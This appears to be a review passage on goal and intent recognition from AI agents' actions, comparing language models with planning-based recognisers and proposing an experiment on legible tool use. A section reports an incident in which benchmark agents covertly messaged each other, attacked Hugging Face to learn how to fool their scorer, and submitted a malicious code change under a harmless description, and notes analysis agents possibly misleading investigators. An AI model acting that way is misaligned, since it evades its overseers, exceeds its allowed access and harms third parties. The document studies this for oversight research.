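### Language models on planning benchmarks

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) compares four language models with the landmark method of Pereira and colleagues. Each model received the PDDL domain, the start state, the candidate goals and the observed actions, but no worked examples. This is the same kind of information that the observer of the two-door grid had. The model had to give every goal a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, name the goal or goals with the highest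 score, and then explain its choice.

Two of the models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, are commercial OpenAI products, and GPT-5.4 was the company's strongest model at the time of the tests. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B, are small enough to run on a single computer. The problems came from block stacking (20 candidate goals on average), campus activities (2), a delivery domain called Driverlog (7) and robots moving containers at a dock (7). The dock plans averaged about 52 actions.

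An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among those the recogniser ranked highest, so a recogniser could raise its accuracy by naming many goals. The researchers also report precision, the chance of being right if the observer picks one of the named goals at random, which gives less credit for longer lists. The table shows both as percentages, averaged over all the problems.

| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions seen | Precision, 10% | Accuracy, 50% | Precision, 50% | Accuracy, 100% | Precision, 100% |
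|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45 | 39 | 69 | 64 | 99 | 89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 28 | 77 | 54 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 15 | 45 | 32 | 79 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 16 | 36 | 23 | 45 | 32 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 25 | 24 |

GPT-OSS scored better than the landmark method when few actions were visible, mostly because it named more goals. With a tenth of the actions visible, it named 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. Naming 4.9 goals at random would include the true goal about a third of the time. The landmark method had higher precision until the whole plan was visible, when GPT-OSS overtook it.

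GPT-4o's accuracy hardly improved as more actions became visible. It fell from 44% to 32% when the visible share rose from 10% to 30%, and was only 45% with every action visible. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the model relies on prior knowledge of the domain and doesn't update on the actions. They add that this knowledge is enough to match the landmark method when 10% of the actions are visible. That seems too generous, because GPT-4o's precision at 10% was less than half the landmark method's.

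The landmark method was also much faster, taking 2 to 5 seconds per problem. GPT-OSS, running on one graphics card, took from half a minute to over three minutes.

These results show little about how early a language model can recognise a goal, because the visible actions came from anywhere in the plan, as in Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 tests. Someone following a log as it grows instead sees every call made so far and no later ones.

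### Mistakes in the explanations

Gusmão and colleagues also read some of GPT-4o's explanations for the block-stacking problems and found that they often contradicted its scores. One explanation included the claim that a certain block appeared in none of the candidate goals, although it appeared in several. In another case, GPT-4o correctly identified the facts that distinguished the goals and then gave every goal the same score.

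GPT-5.4 reasoned better about the blocks but settled on an answer too soon. In one problem with 30% of the actions visible, it narrowed the list to four goals, including the right one, and then chose a wrong one. In another, all the actions were visible, but it still worked out the wrong final tower.

GPT-OSS mostly worked out which facts were true after the observed actions and compared them with each goal. This method is sensible when the whole plan is observed, but when actions were missing, GPT-OSS sometimes mistook a halfway arrangement for the final one. Missing actions also made the observed sequence look impossible, because a block might appear in the robot's hand without having been picked up. GPT-OSS ignored this in one problem, and in another it concluded that it couldn't infer anything and scored all the goals equally. Qwen sometimes refused to answer for the same reason, and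 often returned nothing.

Some of these errors may come from the prompt, which didn't mention that actions could be missing. The landmark method is designed to handle missing actions, and the language model might have done better if the prompt had mentioned them.

Longer reasoning may explain some of GPT-OSS's lead, which is another weakness in the comparison between the models. The researchers asked for the scores before the explanation to stop the models from reasoning first. But GPT-OSS produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens per problem, far more than the answer needed, so it probably worked through the problem before answering. GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900. More tokens didn't guarantee better results, since Qwen produced the most and did worst.

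All the models gave less weight to candidate goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour whichever came first. Their order does not affect any of the planning-based rules.

### Inferring a goal without a list

Most people who read logs have no list of candidate goals. In *IntentMiner*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can reconstruct the user's request from an agent's tool calls alone. They were concerned about privacy, because a company that runs a Model Context Protocol server sees the calls an agent makes to it but not the user's message, and may be able to work out what the user wanted.

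In their method, the language model guesses the purpose of each tool call from the tool's name and description, refines the guess using the arguments, and checks it against the result. It then combines the guesses for all the calls into one sentence. The tests used ToolACE, a collection of artificial conversations between users and agents. Three other language models judged whether each sentence matched the user's request.

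| Model that inferred the request | Share judged to match |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 | 77% |
| Qwen3 | 73% |

These are good results, since the models had no list to choose from, but the calls revealed a lot. In one example, the agent calls a tool named Heart_Healthy_Food_Recommender with arguments that include high blood pressure and prediabetes. The inferred request, to manage these conditions through diet, nearly follows from the name. An observer would learn much less from a call like read_config, and an agent that does everything through a command line uses the same tool name for every call.

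Arguments also supply details that no planning-based recogniser would use. When Yao and colleagues removed the arguments, a model that should have inferred an interest in the languages of Brazil inferred only that the user was asking about an unspecified country. Leaving out any of the three steps cut the share of matches by 14 to 22%.

Yao and colleagues gave the models the whole log, so the experiment doesn't show how early in the log a model could have guessed the goal. They compared their method only with simpler prompts for the same models, which did worse. A planner would have been hard to include in the comparison, because the tools had no action models and the requests had no list of alternatives. Even when a model's sentence is judged to match, the observer can't learn from it how likely the other explanations were.

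They suggest that an agent could protect its user by making extra requests. For example, an agent asking about HIV medication could also request a popular-science article on HIV, so that the user seems to be a medical professional. This is simulation, in the terms used for deceptive routes. They haven't tested this idea.

### Clicks, screens and several goals at once

Related work tries to infer a person's goal from their clicks and typing. *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (2024) introduced the task of describing that goal in a sentence. It points out that this is the reverse of having a program follow an instruction in an app. Existing records of instructions and the actions that carried them out can therefore serve as test data.

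A click is harder to interpret than a tool call. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) notes that a record of where someone clicked on the screen does not by itself show what they intended. Its method has a model compare the screenshots from before and after each click to identify what changed, then groups the changes into larger activities. A log of tool calls already contains much of this information, because each call has a name and arguments.

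People also pursue several goals in one sitting. In an example from *Small Models, Big Results* (2025), a user opens a bank statement in their email and then replies to their boss about a project. A recogniser that assumes a single goal would look for a plan that explains both. *Act2Intention* (2026) instead uses a model to divide the actions into sessions and describe the intention behind each. The model then predicts the next intention from the earlier ones, the time and a profile of the user. This prediction plays much the same role as a prior learned from an agent's past behaviour.

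In *Small Models, Big Results*, small models summarise each step and then turn the summaries into a goal. Before training, another prompt deletes from the example answers any detail that doesn't appear in the summaries. This probably matters because a model trained on answers with extra details could learn to invent details.

### Why the two kinds of observer fail differently

A planning-based observer can consider only the goals and actions in its model, so it can't recognise the goal of the agent that was documenting library versions in the repository. An error in its map can also lead it to infer the wrong goal. But someone who knows the rule, the map, the priors and β can recalculate the result and find the assumption that caused the mistake.

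A language model doesn't have these limits. It can propose documentation as a possible task, and nobody has to write down what reading a lockfile achieves. But it writes its scores as part of its answer, and they need not follow from any calculation. As GPT-4o's contradictions show, the explanation doesn't reliably account for the scores. An observer who gets a wrong answer can't tell whether the model misread the log, missed a goal in the middle of the list or weighed the evidence badly.

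A language model's probabilities may also be uncalibrated, so that goals it scores at 0.7 turn out to be the true goal much more or less often than 70% of the time. On the dock problems with half the actions visible, GPT-5.4 named a single favourite almost every time and was right in 26% of cases. This suggests overconfidence but doesn't prove it, since a favourite among seven goals could have a score of only 0.2. A supervisor deciding whether to interrupt an agent would need to know whether the model was overconfident or had only a weak favourite. The soft rule's probabilities can be wrong too, but only if β, the priors or the costs are wrong, and the supervisor can change those.

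*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines language models with inverse planning, which works backwards from actions to the beliefs and goals that would make them sensible. A language model suggests possible explanations and actions, and inverse planning weighs them. Adding inverse planning helped small language models most.

In the repository, a language model might add documentation to the list of tasks, with a plan that reads the test and the lockfile in either order and then writes the notes. After the two reads, the soft rule gives documentation a probability of 0.48 and the other two tasks 0.26 each. If the agent then writes the notes, the probability of documentation rises to 0.68. Without the model's suggestion, the observer would have split its probability evenly between the other two tasks, both of which are wrong.

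The hybrid still depends on the language model proposing the right task and describing its steps correctly, and Babu and Iyer found that models often misdescribe the effects of tools. Weighing the possible explanations also becomes harder if they can be any sentence instead of items on a short list. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), which infers people's preferences from their web browsing, also assumes that people act rationally given their beliefs. But it notes that an exact posterior over every belief a sentence could express is intractable, so a language model has to propose beliefs that would explain the actions.

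### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit one specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were meant to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

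OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed that the scorer would read their logs and reject a flag obtained without solving the task as intended. They hoped that records of earlier runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show them how to fool it.

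The investigators did not rely on actions alone. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. For 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, they had a language model list every motive that appeared in the reasoning:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
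| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified the main motive as understanding the scorer in about 60 of them, and as finding solutions or records of other runs in about 30. METR cautions that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that its staff had no time to check the classifications carefully.

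Actions alone probably would not have answered the question. Downloading a private set of transcripts is a reasonable step both for an agent that wants answers and for one that wants to study the scorer, and it takes the same effort for both. Even the reasoning showed more than one motive for nearly every agent, while the recognisers in the planning literature look for one true goal.

A planner with an accurate model of the test would have been misled in another way. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated. A cost-based observer who knew this would have seen the attack as an enormous detour and taken it as strong evidence that the agents did not want to pass. To explain the attack, the observer would have needed a model of the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer. Ramírez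 and Geffner's POMDP method can represent such a belief, but only if someone thinks to include it. Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and no method based on efficient plans handles that well.

The investigation also used language models as observers on a large scale. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, and many had millions of tokens, so agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. These agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, such as reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule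 out that the analysis was deliberately misleading in places, though it noticed no case of this.

The logs were not completely reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts, some recorded tool calls differed from what had actually run, though all the cases METR saw were small tests. The reasoning and messages were therefore useful evidence about the calls, just as the calls were about them.

### Calls chosen to be understood

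The agents in the attack communicated through tool calls, by creating folders in a shared software store and writing their messages in the folder names. But other agents understood these messages by reading the words, not by inferring a goal from the choice of action.

No published experiment seems to have made a tool-calling agent choose or order its calls so that an observer understands its goal sooner. *EPISTEME* (2026), one of two recent studies that come close, adds two required fields to a coding agent's command-line tool, for the type of action and the reason for it. The software that runs the agent compares the files before and after each command and records any mismatch with the declared type or reason. This gives an observer a statement of intent with every call and a way to check it, but the agent has no incentive to reorder its calls.

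*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) chooses which steps of a plan an agent should tell a person about, and in what order. It uses a Bayesian model of the listener to calculate how informative each combination of steps would be. In a study with people, the researchers compared this method with describing the plan from its first step onwards or from its last step backwards. On average, the most informative steps to mention were those that directly bring about part of the goal. For a coding agent, these would usually be the edits. The agent can mention its edits first, but it has to make them after the reads they depend on.

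A proper test of legible tool use would need several tasks that begin with the same kinds of calls and give the agent some choice over their order. The repository is too small for this, because reordering its two reads can reveal the goal only one call earlier. Longer tasks, with five or ten reads that the agent could make in any order, would allow a larger effect.

The same language model should then do each task under four conditions:

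- It works as usual.
- Its instructions ask it to make its goal clear through its choice of calls, without adding any.
- It follows an order that a legible planner has chosen.
- It works as usual but states its goal in a sentence at the start.

The researchers would also have to record how many calls each run took and whether it succeeded, since an agent that orders its reads with an observer in mind may do the task less well.

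The observers should include a planning-based recogniser with a hand-written action model, a language model from a different developer, and people. MacNally and colleagues' planner helped some simulated observers and not others, so success with only one observer would prove little. After every call, each observer would see the log so far, with the agent's own text included only in the condition with a stated goal. The observer would then give a probability to each listed task and to "something else".

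The researchers could score each run the way Persiani and Hellström score a plan, by how close the observer is on average to certainty about the true goal. They should also check the observer's calibration and count the calls made before it rates the true task as clearly the most likely.

Some runs should use a task that isn't on the list, to see whether the observers notice. Others should replace names like read_test with neutral ones. Language models do much worse at planning when researchers disguise the names of objects and actions, and an observer that recognises the goal only from a tool's name isn't using the order of the calls.
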